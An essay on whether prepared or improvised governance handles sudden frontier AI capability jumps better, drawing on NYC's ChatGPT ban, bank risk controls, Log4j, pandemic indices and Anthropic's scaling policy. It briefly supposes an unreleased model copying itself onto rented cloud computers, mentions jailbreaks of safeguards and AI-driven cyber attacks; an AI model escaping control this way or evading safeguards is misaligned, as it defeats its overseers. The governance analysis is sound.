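# Pre-positioned and improvised governance when a frontier AI capability arrives suddenly

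## What it means to have governance in place before a new capability arrives

An organisation's AI governance is the set of arrangements by which it decides which AI systems to build, release or use, and how to protect itself when others use them. Some organisations make these arrangements in advance, while others make them after a new system has appeared and they have to act. The difference became important in 2026, when several frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable available at the time) proved far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than most organisations had planned for.

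New York City's schools faced a milder version of the problem three years earlier. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The city's education department blocked it on school networks and devices in December at schools' request, according to Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*, and officials confirmed the block to the press on 3 January 2023. They feared harm to students' learning and doubted the safety and accuracy of the content, Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported. In May, the schools' chancellor, David Banks, conceded in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear and risk" had overlooked what the tool could do for students, though he still thought the initial caution was justified. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk'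 Ban* (2023) reported the same day that the schools had lifted the ban. Other districts had meanwhile copied the ban, as Klein noted in *180 Degree Turn* (2023).

The reversal does not show that the block was wrong. In September 2026 the city restricted AI in schools again, with a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI up to 8th grade that affects nearly 600,000 children. The new policy, described in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), has an end date, exceptions for students with disabilities and some others, pilots for at most 50,000 high school students, a review of every classroom tool, and a coalition that must publish recommendations. The 2023 statement, as the press quoted it, gave reasons but no end date or criteria for lifting the block. New York City Public Schools (2026) issued the schools' first general guidance on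 AI, which a task force and an advisory council helped write, more than three years after the block.

### The terms and the parts

Pre-positioned governance means decision rights, registers, committees, triggers and procedures that exist and have authority before the event that requires them. Improvised governance means working out who decides, on what evidence and by what rule, after the event has begun. A capability jump is a gain in what AI models can do that is larger or earlier than an organisation assumed in its plans, so the same model can be a jump for a school but not for a laboratory.

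The jumps of 2026 surprised specialists too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend.

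Suppose a hospital already has governance in place when its security staff learn that a new model is good at finding flaws in the kind of software that holds its patient records. They check the risk register (a maintained list of risks, each with an owner, a rating, current controls and agreed next actions) to find out who owns the risk of an attack on those records. The entry also has a trigger, a condition written in advance that starts a specified action when met. For example, if a government evaluator has seen a model complete a full simulated attack on a company network, the owner must convene the AI committee within two days. Mythos Preview would have met that condition, since it finished a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of AISI's 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security.

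The staff then report their finding through an escalation route, the agreed path to someone with authority to act on it. Here that is a committee with delegated authority, which can take a system offline or spend money without going back to the board. If the hospital's engineers want to use the model to find the flaws first, they go through an authorisation process, in which a named person or body permits, limits or refuses the use and records the reasons. The staff have already rehearsed the whole plan.

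Many AI committees may not meet this definition because they cannot decide anything. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by Sedgwick, a risk and claims company, in which 70% of Fortune 500 executives said that their companies had AI risk committees and 14% said that they were fully ready to deploy AI. The 14% figure is self-reported and concerns readiness to deploy AI, not readiness for the sudden arrival of a new capability. Still, having a committee looks like a poor indicator that an organisation is prepared.

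### Release, adoption and exposure

When a new model arrives, an organisation may face one or more of three decisions. One is the release decision, in which a developer chooses whether to release a model and to whom. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. *What Corporate Boards Need to Know and Do About Anthropic's Mythos* (Zukis and Webb, 2026) describes the result as a temporary shift in the balance of power between attackers and defenders.

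An adoption decision is an organisation's choice about whether to use a model, such as New York's block on ChatGPT. An exposure decision is its choice of how to defend itself when others use the model. New York's block left the exposure decision open, because a student could still use ChatGPT on a phone to write an essay, and teachers had to decide what to do about that.

A new AI capability can expose organisations that have never bought an AI product. On 21 October 2026 the foundation that maintains PHP, a programming language reportedly used on about 70% of websites, announced two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. Two security groups had found them with the help of AI models, and details leaked before a patch was ready, according to Sundararajan in *Black October*. Anyone running a PHP server then had to decide quickly what to do about their exposure.

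### What counts as responding better

Four measures make the comparison checkable:

1. the time to an authorised decision;
2. whether the organisation had to reverse the decision;
3. whether it found and contained the harm or weakness;
4. whether an accountable person and reasons are on record.

New York acted quickly, blocking ChatGPT about a month after it appeared, but was slow to reverse the block, which lasted about five months. Containment was partial because the block covered only the department's own networks and devices. The department gave its reasons publicly, but through a spokesperson, and the published statement named no decision-maker.

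The measures can be misleading. A fast decision can be a bad one, and a reversal may be a sensible response to new evidence. Lifting a restriction because a condition written in advance has been met does not count as a reversal. The fourth measure almost automatically favours prepared organisations, because keeping such records is part of being prepared. It is therefore weaker evidence that preparation works than containment is.

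### Why preparation might help

The simplest mechanism is that there are fewer steps between a finding and a decision. As an illustration, an organisation with nothing in place might need 5 days to find an owner for the problem, 10 to form a group and 5 for legal review, a total of 20 days before anyone can decide. A standing committee that meets within 2 days would save at least 18 of those days.

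These figures depend on the assumptions. If the three steps can run at the same time, the improvised route takes 10 days and the saving falls to 8. If the steps run in sequence but both organisations also need 10 days to test the model, the totals become 30 and 12 days. The saving is still 18 days, but the ratio drops from 10:1 to 2.5:1. An organisation that improvises once and keeps its group together also has a standing committee for the next model.

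It is also easier to agree on who should decide before a model arrives, because nobody yet knows which department will want it and which will want it stopped, so colleagues can discuss authority without fighting over the outcome. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that states need to know well before a danger threshold is crossed who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that if officials improvise the process, getting through it may depend as much on good relations with them as on safety.

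A third mechanism is information. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, reports that the PHP2Shell attacks a manufacturer has confirmed came through the management interfaces of firewalls, which few people think of as running PHP. An organisation could look up which of its systems run PHP if it had a list of those systems, their owners and their software, detailed enough to include the components inside a firewall. Without such groundwork, officials attend to whatever they happen to notice, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins call "governance by streetlight".

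Commitments made early may hold better against commercial or political pressure. AI developers have adopted "if-then" commitments, which require them to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability. They make these commitments before they know what they would lose by delaying. The commitments may still fail when the capability arrives. Published thresholds differ between developers, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one, and without enforcement developers tend to give in to pressure to keep pace with rivals, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

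The last mechanism is practice. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies have clear internal triggers but lack protocols for responding together, so the critical conversations may take place for the first time during a crisis. The remedies it proposes (precommitment, shared protocols and standing venues) come from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has yet run a controlled comparison of prepared and unprepared organisations facing an AI shock.

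### How much time there may be

Researchers have estimated how long defenders have to prepare for one kind of exposure, the arrival of a capability in open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and can monitor use and ban users, but anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. Defenders can therefore prepare between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

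AISI found the closed model whose results each open model matched and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On a long simulated attack across a network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older, though AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

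AISI cautions that none of this predicts how soon open models will repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Anthropic expected many other companies to get there within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives that lag for the newer GLM-5.3. Lambert (2026), who says he is not a cyber expert, thinks GLM-5.3 has already reached Mythos's level, which would mean a lag of less than six months. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he writes that he had argued even an open Mythos in April would have been "fine", but was no longer sure after October's run of flaws. Planning for a four-month lag seems prudent.

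Four months is about 120 days, and the improvised route in the calculation above uses a sixth of them. That delay is wasteful but not fatal, which suggests that on this timescale the work after the decision matters more than how quickly people meet to make it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because a few weeks' lead may have been all that defenders needed to patch their software, whereas vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

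A single software flaw leaves much less time to respond. Hacktron reports that Amazon's security researchers recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the public announcement and the patch. A committee that meets within two days is too slow for such a case, so it helps to have an engineer who already has permission to disconnect a server.

### The case for judgement on the day

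People who distrust plans have a good argument. A capability jump is by definition something the plan did not assume, so the plan is likely to be wrong just when people turn to it. A wrong plan can do more damage than no plan. Staff follow it when they should be looking at the facts, and managers with a full register feel prepared and stop asking questions. If the written threshold does not quite fit the event, people spend the first week arguing about whether it applies. People who improvise can at least base their decisions on what happened.

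Mengesha and colleagues favour planning, but they supply some of the best evidence for this view. They write that what governments build for one scenario rarely works well for another. Twelve of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them. Research on failed plans in finance and public health also supports this view.

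New York's block on ChatGPT relied partly on governance that was already in place. The education department added ChatGPT to an existing list of restricted websites, alongside YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, from which schools could request exceptions. The list explains much of the department's speed. It probably also shaped the decision, because the department could use it only to block or allow a site, which left open the hard question of how to teach and assess writing once a machine could produce it.

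The best reply distinguishes the plan for an event from the arrangements for deciding how to respond. Mengesha and colleagues take the case of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Governments can ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need without knowing how likely it is. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) sets a similar test, that the arrangements should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. On this view, a detailed plan may well fail when capabilities jump suddenly, but clearly assigned responsibility, an up-to-date inventory and a committee with real authority keep most of their value.

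The evidence for the reply is still thin. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities that a government might need in an AI crisis, but their pilot rated only 13 of them, each at most twice, and the research team did the rating. The ability to mobilise institutions ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, but almost at the bottom under a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. The pilot also gave some support to improvisation. In the cyber and biological scenarios, the raters judged several capabilities usable without special preparation because existing institutions could absorb part of the work. They were much less hopeful about scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

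## Earlier shocks: bank risk controls in 2008, the Log4j flaw and pandemic plans

Researchers have records of both preparation and outcome for three shocks outside AI: the financial crisis of 2007–08, a flaw discovered in 2021 in the software component Log4j, and the COVID-19 pandemic. The bank evidence favours preparation when the people in charge of it have real power. The Log4j evidence also favours preparation, but is mostly testimony. In early studies of the pandemic, the countries rated best prepared seemed to do no better than the rest. Signs that preparation protected them appeared only in later studies, which corrected the death figures or followed the pandemic for longer.

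### Risk managers with power

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether US banks with stronger risk management before the 2008 crisis lost less in it. Of the 100 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) at the end of 2007, they studied the 72 with publicly traded shares, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They collected six facts about each company from its filings for every year from 1994 to 2009.

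Four of the facts concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the whole company: whether the company had one, whether that person ranked as an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk: whether any of its independent directors had experience in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six into a risk management index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between companies. They therefore did not have to choose the weights themselves.

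The index uses pay as a rough measure of power because job titles are a poor guide to it. By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent. Over the whole period, however, that officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records. In 69% of the records, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

The researchers measured losses by tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days. In 2007 and 2008, a company whose index had been one standard deviation higher in 2005–06 had a tail risk about 10.6% lower, so an average fall of 8% on those days would instead have been about 7.1%. Companies with a higher index also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Ellul and Yerramilli advise great caution about the size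 of these crisis effects, because a simple comparison between companies cannot account for unmeasured differences.

An obvious objection is that a cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a strong risk officer, in which case the index is only a symptom of caution. The researchers tried several ways around this:

- They measured the index before the crisis, so that crisis losses could not have caused it.
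- They compared each company with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010, which removes the effect of any permanent trait, such as a cautious culture. A rise of one standard deviation in the index still went with a tail risk 13.2% lower in the following year.
- They allowed for each company's tail risk in the two previous years, in case past trouble had shaped both its controls and its current risk.
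- They used an instrument, meaning something that moves a company's index but should not otherwise affect its losses. This was the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among *other* companies of similar size. The part of a company's index that this instrument predicted also went with better results in the crisis.

The instrument is the most ambitious of these tests and the easiest to doubt. Companies of similar size often share regulators and lines of business, so what happened to a company's peers could have affected its losses in some other way, even with controls for size. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole link. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2016), in *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk*, found that the index was significantly lower at banks with materialistic chief executives, which suggests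 one possible common cause. A new chief executive can weaken the controls and raise the risks at the same time, and comparing a bank with its own past does not remove that effect.

It is also unclear what the stronger risk managers did. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that these managers spotted the danger as early as 2006, when mortgage securities were still easy to sell. Companies with a higher index held fewer of the riskier securities, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the biggest companies' disproportionately large holdings. So the study is better evidence that strong controls go with smaller losses than that they speed up an organisation's response to a crisis.

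An organisation that improvises through its first shock may not be ready for the next. The banks with the highest tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it any more than the others did.

### Committees that the law required

In 2010, the US Congress made part of this preparation compulsory. The Dodd-Frank Act required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had both, so the law created something close to an experiment. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used it in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* to test whether the new posts and committees reduced risk.

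The researchers had data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. In one test, they compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to change with the change at banks that had complied before it passed. Other new rules affected both groups, so their effects should largely cancel out. In another test, they compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. For the risk committee requirement, for example, they used banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets. Neither test showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, but the researchers could not attribute the fall to the committees or the risk officers.

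Balasubramanyan and colleagues see their result as complementing the earlier study, because they tested whether a bank had a committee or an officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the officer had and how active and experienced the committee was. A bank can comply with the law while treating the requirement as a nuisance. Banks did write more about risk, and the word appeared 170 times in the average annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite research finding that financial institutions' voluntary risk committees had a largely symbolic effect, and that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. The researchers who found the increase in derivatives use attribute it to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to behave less responsibly afterwards.

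This is the strongest causal design among the studies of these three shocks, but its scope is narrow. The banks near the thresholds were mid-sized, and no shock comparable to 2008 occurred in the years after they complied. A committee that makes no difference to a bank's ordinary risk might still help it decide quickly in an emergency, but nobody could observe that between 2011 and 2015.

### Log4j and the search for affected systems

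Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. On 9 December 2021, news spread online of a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The US government's vulnerability database rated it 10, the maximum severity score. Nobody had a list of where Log4j was in use, so defenders had to search their own systems while attackers were searching too. One technology company saw a spike in scanning within two hours of publication, and five days later the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second.

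These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, heard from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It found that the organisations that responded most effectively knew where they used Log4j. They also already had the technical resources and mature processes to manage their assets, assess the risk and mobilise their staff and partners. Few organisations could do all this quickly enough.

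For others the work was long and labor-intensive. One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on protecting its own networks, which is more than 16 years of full-time work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. Such efforts often lasted weeks or months and delayed other important work, including the repair of other flaws. The board also warned that burnout could drive people out of the profession. It did not say how well prepared the department had been, or how many hours a better-prepared department of the same size had needed. The figure therefore shows how much work the flaw caused, but not how much of it preparation would have saved.

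The US government's response included a trigger written in advance. On 3 November 2021, five weeks before the flaw became public, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix every flaw listed in its new catalogue and to report on their progress. CISA added Log4j to the catalogue on 10 December, the day after the disclosure. The November order already required agencies to fix listed flaws, so CISA did not have to decide that day whether they had a duty to act. On 17 December it issued an emergency directive that gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw.

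CISA also improvised a good deal. On 13 December it published a list of affected products, compiled with help from outside researchers, and it opened chat channels where companies and officials could exchange information. Many defenders first heard of the flaw on Twitter. Companies with mature security combined their existing teams with new ones formed to respond to the flaw.

Some preparation did not help. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so in theory it should show at once whether the program contains Log4j. The board spoke with groups representing organisations that used such lists, and none reported having found a vulnerable copy of Log4j with one. The lists lacked standard formats and often omitted version numbers.

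An established procedure may have done harm. The Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, had clear rules for reviewing and releasing code, and it developed the repair in public as usual. It posted a trial version on 6 December without a security warning. Three days later, a Chinese security company published a partly redacted image of a working attack and an analysis of the trial version. The board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had discovered the flaw by studying the repair, but could not verify this. Apache then issued the official repair earlier than planned.

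After that repair, researchers found more flaws, and Apache released further versions on 14, 18 and 28 December. An organisation that had updated everything over the first weekend had to do much of the work again, so it needed a process that was repeatable as well as fast.

The board's conclusion about preparation is plausible, but participation was voluntary, the board had only 90 days, and it did not reach sectors such as medical devices. Companies that coped well may also have been richer or better staffed, and they had reason to credit their own processes. The board also could not compare the damage organisations suffered. It learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it found no authoritative source on how often attackers had succeeded. The review therefore provides informed testimony about which organisations found the response easier, but it does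 not measure how much harm their preparation prevented.

### The countries with the best scores

The Global Health Security Index was an attempt to measure national preparedness for epidemics. It appeared in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19, and scored 195 countries on disease prevention, detection, rapid response, health systems, compliance with international norms and the general risk environment. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. *A Retrospective Global Assessment of Factors Associated With COVID-19 Policies* points out that in 2020 the United States reported one of the highest numbers of cases per person.

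Researchers soon tested the index against results. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that it did not correlate with how quickly countries detected the disease or with how many people died. Neither did the Joint External Evaluation, a preparedness assessment that the World Health Organization runs with volunteering countries. Another study from that year, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached a similar conclusion about the rich countries of the OECD. In several studies, countries rated better prepared had more deaths, a pattern that *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) tried to explain.

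Differences in record-keeping and age could produce this result even if preparation saved lives. Countries with good laboratories and registries record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose that COVID-19 kills 100 people per 100,000 in a well-prepared country that records 90% of those deaths, and 200 per 100,000 in a poorly prepared country that records 30%. The official rates will be 90 and 60, so the safer country will look worse. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

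*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for both. It held national income constant and estimated the ratio by which the death rate 300 days after a country's first reported case changed with each additional 10% on the index. A ratio below 1 means that better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

| Deaths compared | Ratio for each 10% on the index | Range of uncertainty |
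|---|---|---|
| As officially reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, each 10% increase on the index was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, though the uncertainty range for the ratio of death rates just reaches 1.00, which would mean no difference. The link was stronger at 100 days, when the ratio was 0.84 and the whole range was below 1. Among the Joint External Evaluation's scores, the one for detecting disease had the strongest link, with a ratio of 0.73. This gives some support to the earlier point about AI that preparation helps by supplying information.

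Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a similar reversal over time without making these corrections. In the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom, higher scores were at first associated with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores were associated with fewer deaths (−0.55). Countries were vaccinating their populations during part of this period, so the change may partly reflect their ability to buy and distribute vaccines rather than a better early response.

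Goldschmidt found that prepared countries did worst at the beginning, which is when the 2024 study found the strongest protection. The two studies used different samples and measured time differently. Goldschmidt used calendar dates, while the 2024 study counted from each country's first reported case. Calendar dates do not account for the fact that countries the virus reached early had less time to learn from others.

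The later work is a good reason to stop citing the index as proof that preparation is useless, but it is much weaker evidence that preparation works. The corrected figures depend on estimates of unrecorded deaths, and comparing whole countries cannot separate the effect of a plan from that of competent government or public trust, even with income held constant. The average advantage is also small enough that a top-ranked country can still do badly, as the United States did.

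### Plans written to reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke offered an explanation for why preparation fails in this way. He described "fantasy documents", plans that organisations write for disasters they have little ability to control. His cases include the oil industry's plans for cleaning up a huge spill off Alaska, plans to evacuate part of Long Island after an accident at a nuclear power station, and US civil defence plans for nuclear war. Planners had almost no experience of such events, so they reasoned from something familiar, for instance by treating an evacuation under nuclear attack as a larger version of an ordinary one.

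Clarke argues that these plans still help the organisations that write them, by persuading regulators, the public and often the planners themselves that someone is in control. This makes it easier to keep running the tankers or the power station. The planners may sincerely believe a plan that nobody has had occasion to test.

This helps to explain why the evidence on preparation is so divided. Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously the possibility that banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with traders, which would make a risk manager the equivalent of a fantasy document. Their index gives more weight to the risk manager's standing than a legal requirement can, and it predicted losses, whereas the committees that Dodd-Frank required had no measurable effect. With Log4j, a working inventory that staff already relied on helped, but the bills of materials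 were useless because nobody had yet made them fit for the purpose.

The pandemic fits the explanation less well. An index compiled from public information can record that a country has a plan or a laboratory, but it cannot easily record whether leaders will listen to the people who run them. Yet correcting the death figures revealed some protection in countries with high scores, which should not have happened if the scores had reflected only plans on paper. Clarke's argument also has a weakness as a general theory, because it is easiest to call a plan a fantasy after it has failed. His cases show that such plans exist and why organisations produce them, but they were not a random sample, so they cannot show how common such plans are.

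### Structures that make room for improvisation

Fire services have had to learn to be both organised and flexible. After the Laguna Fire burned a large area of southern California in 1970, the agencies that had fought it met to examine what had gone wrong. Firefighters had been "freelancing", acting without central direction or coordination with other crews, according to AIHA's *Taking Command of Emergency Response*. The agencies had no common terminology, and it was unclear who reported to whom. In response, they developed the Incident Command System, a standard set of roles, terms and reporting lines that crews from different agencies can use at any emergency.

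*The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001) studied how one fire department used the system and found that its formal structure made flexibility possible. The first officer to arrive takes command and fills only the roles that the fire requires. As the fire grows, more senior officers take over command and the structure expands. People can switch roles without confusion because everyone already knows what each role involves. Authority over a particular decision can also pass to whoever knows most about the problem, even if that person is junior. If the approach is failing, the commander can pull the crews back and reorganise them.

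Within this structure, the department allowed what Bigley and Roberts call constrained improvisation. Firefighters could use a tool for an unintended purpose or depart from a standard routine, provided they stayed within the commander's overall aims and did not endanger other crews. They also had to keep one another informed, so that everyone understood the fire in roughly the same way. A firefighter who cuts a new opening in a roof is improvising, but the commander knows who is up there and can warn the crew inside.

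On this account, preparation and improvisation can work together. The department decided beforehand who was in command and how command would change hands, but left the tactics for each fire to the people at the scene. The Log4j response was partly similar, since CISA's catalogue had already established the agencies' duty to act, while people searched for affected products by whatever means they could devise.

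Bigley and Roberts closely studied one fire department but did not compare it with a department that lacked the system. Their work therefore shows how a standing structure can support improvisation, but not how many fires it helped to put out. The US government built the system into its national emergency arrangements after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that does not establish how effective it is. Fire crews also use the same roles at small fires all year round, an advantage that few other organisations share. A bank or a hospital may face a sudden jump in AI capability only once in several years, so it would have to practise through exercises and lesser incidents, such as an ordinary software flaw.

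## Anthropic: one release with a written trigger and one without

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made two cautious release decisions within a year. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 under a policy it had written in advance. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy did not require this. Comparing decisions by one company removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between banks or countries. However, Anthropic rewrote the policy between the two decisions, and most of the evidence comes from the company.

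### A rule that did not need proof of danger

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force in May 2025, linked capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All earlier models had run under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

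Anthropic did not have to prove that a model could do this. If it could not show that the model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The process had four steps:

1. Staff checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. It was if its performance had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would bring, or if six months of refinements had accumulated.
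2. If so, they tested it thoroughly, including versions without safety training, because an attacker might get around that training. They aimed to finish within about a month.
3. They wrote a report arguing that the model was or was not far enough below the threshold.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision. Before releasing the model, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company.

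Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced that Opus 4 would be the company's first model under ASL-3. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections, and described the activation as a precaution that its policy allowed. It had ruled out the need for them with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that models in the near future might be different. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, stayed under ASL-2, according to the two models' system card, Anthropic's report on their abilities and risks.

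Anthropic could act on a suspicion because it had already built most of what it needed. In October 2024, seven months before the release, it had published non-binding plans for the ASL-3 safeguards. They included classifiers (smaller models that check questions and answers as they pass), slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for repairing the safeguards when someone found a jailbreak (a way to trick the model into ignoring them). According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began work on the standard to prepare for future models, when its newest model did not yet require it.

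On activation, Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 4 to block a narrow range of information about weapons, and set up rewards for people who reported jailbreaks. The classifiers needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the parameters that a thief could use to run it without safeguards. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are very large, this limit makes stealing them slower and easier to notice.

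Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The company argued that the weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. In March it had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from just before the launch, stresses that such policies are voluntary. Each change may have been sensible, but making them so close to a deadline makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company met its standard or adjusted it.

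The episode rates well on speed because Anthropic had made its decision and prepared the safeguards by the day of release. It has not reversed the decision, and it published its reasons. The policy assigned the decision to two office-holders, though the announcement named neither. Containment is harder to judge because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give dangerous help, so there may have been nothing to contain, and because the evidence that the classifiers worked came from the company's own tests.

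### The pledge to pause

If the safeguards were not ready, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had no such measures, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. The company summed up the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

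Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a model for safety reasons in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If one serious rival is careless, Anthropic may not be bound by either promise.

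Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused and others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they end. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the old policy's safeguards for later models might be impossible for a single company to implement.

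In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old pledge would have drawn public scrutiny, and keeping it would have credibly warned that the company considered the danger serious. They also worry that competitors will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report, but it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

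Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They argue that a company with a pledge it does not expect to keep has a reason to understate its risks. On balance, they prefer a weaker policy that the company will follow.

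The pledge was never really tested, so nobody can say whether it would have held. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready in time, and it acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not arisen. The classifiers and security controls remained after the pledge ended, and Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build them. If that is right, a commitment that a company can rewrite is more useful for getting work done early than for restraining the company later. But Anthropic might have built the same safeguards without a policy.

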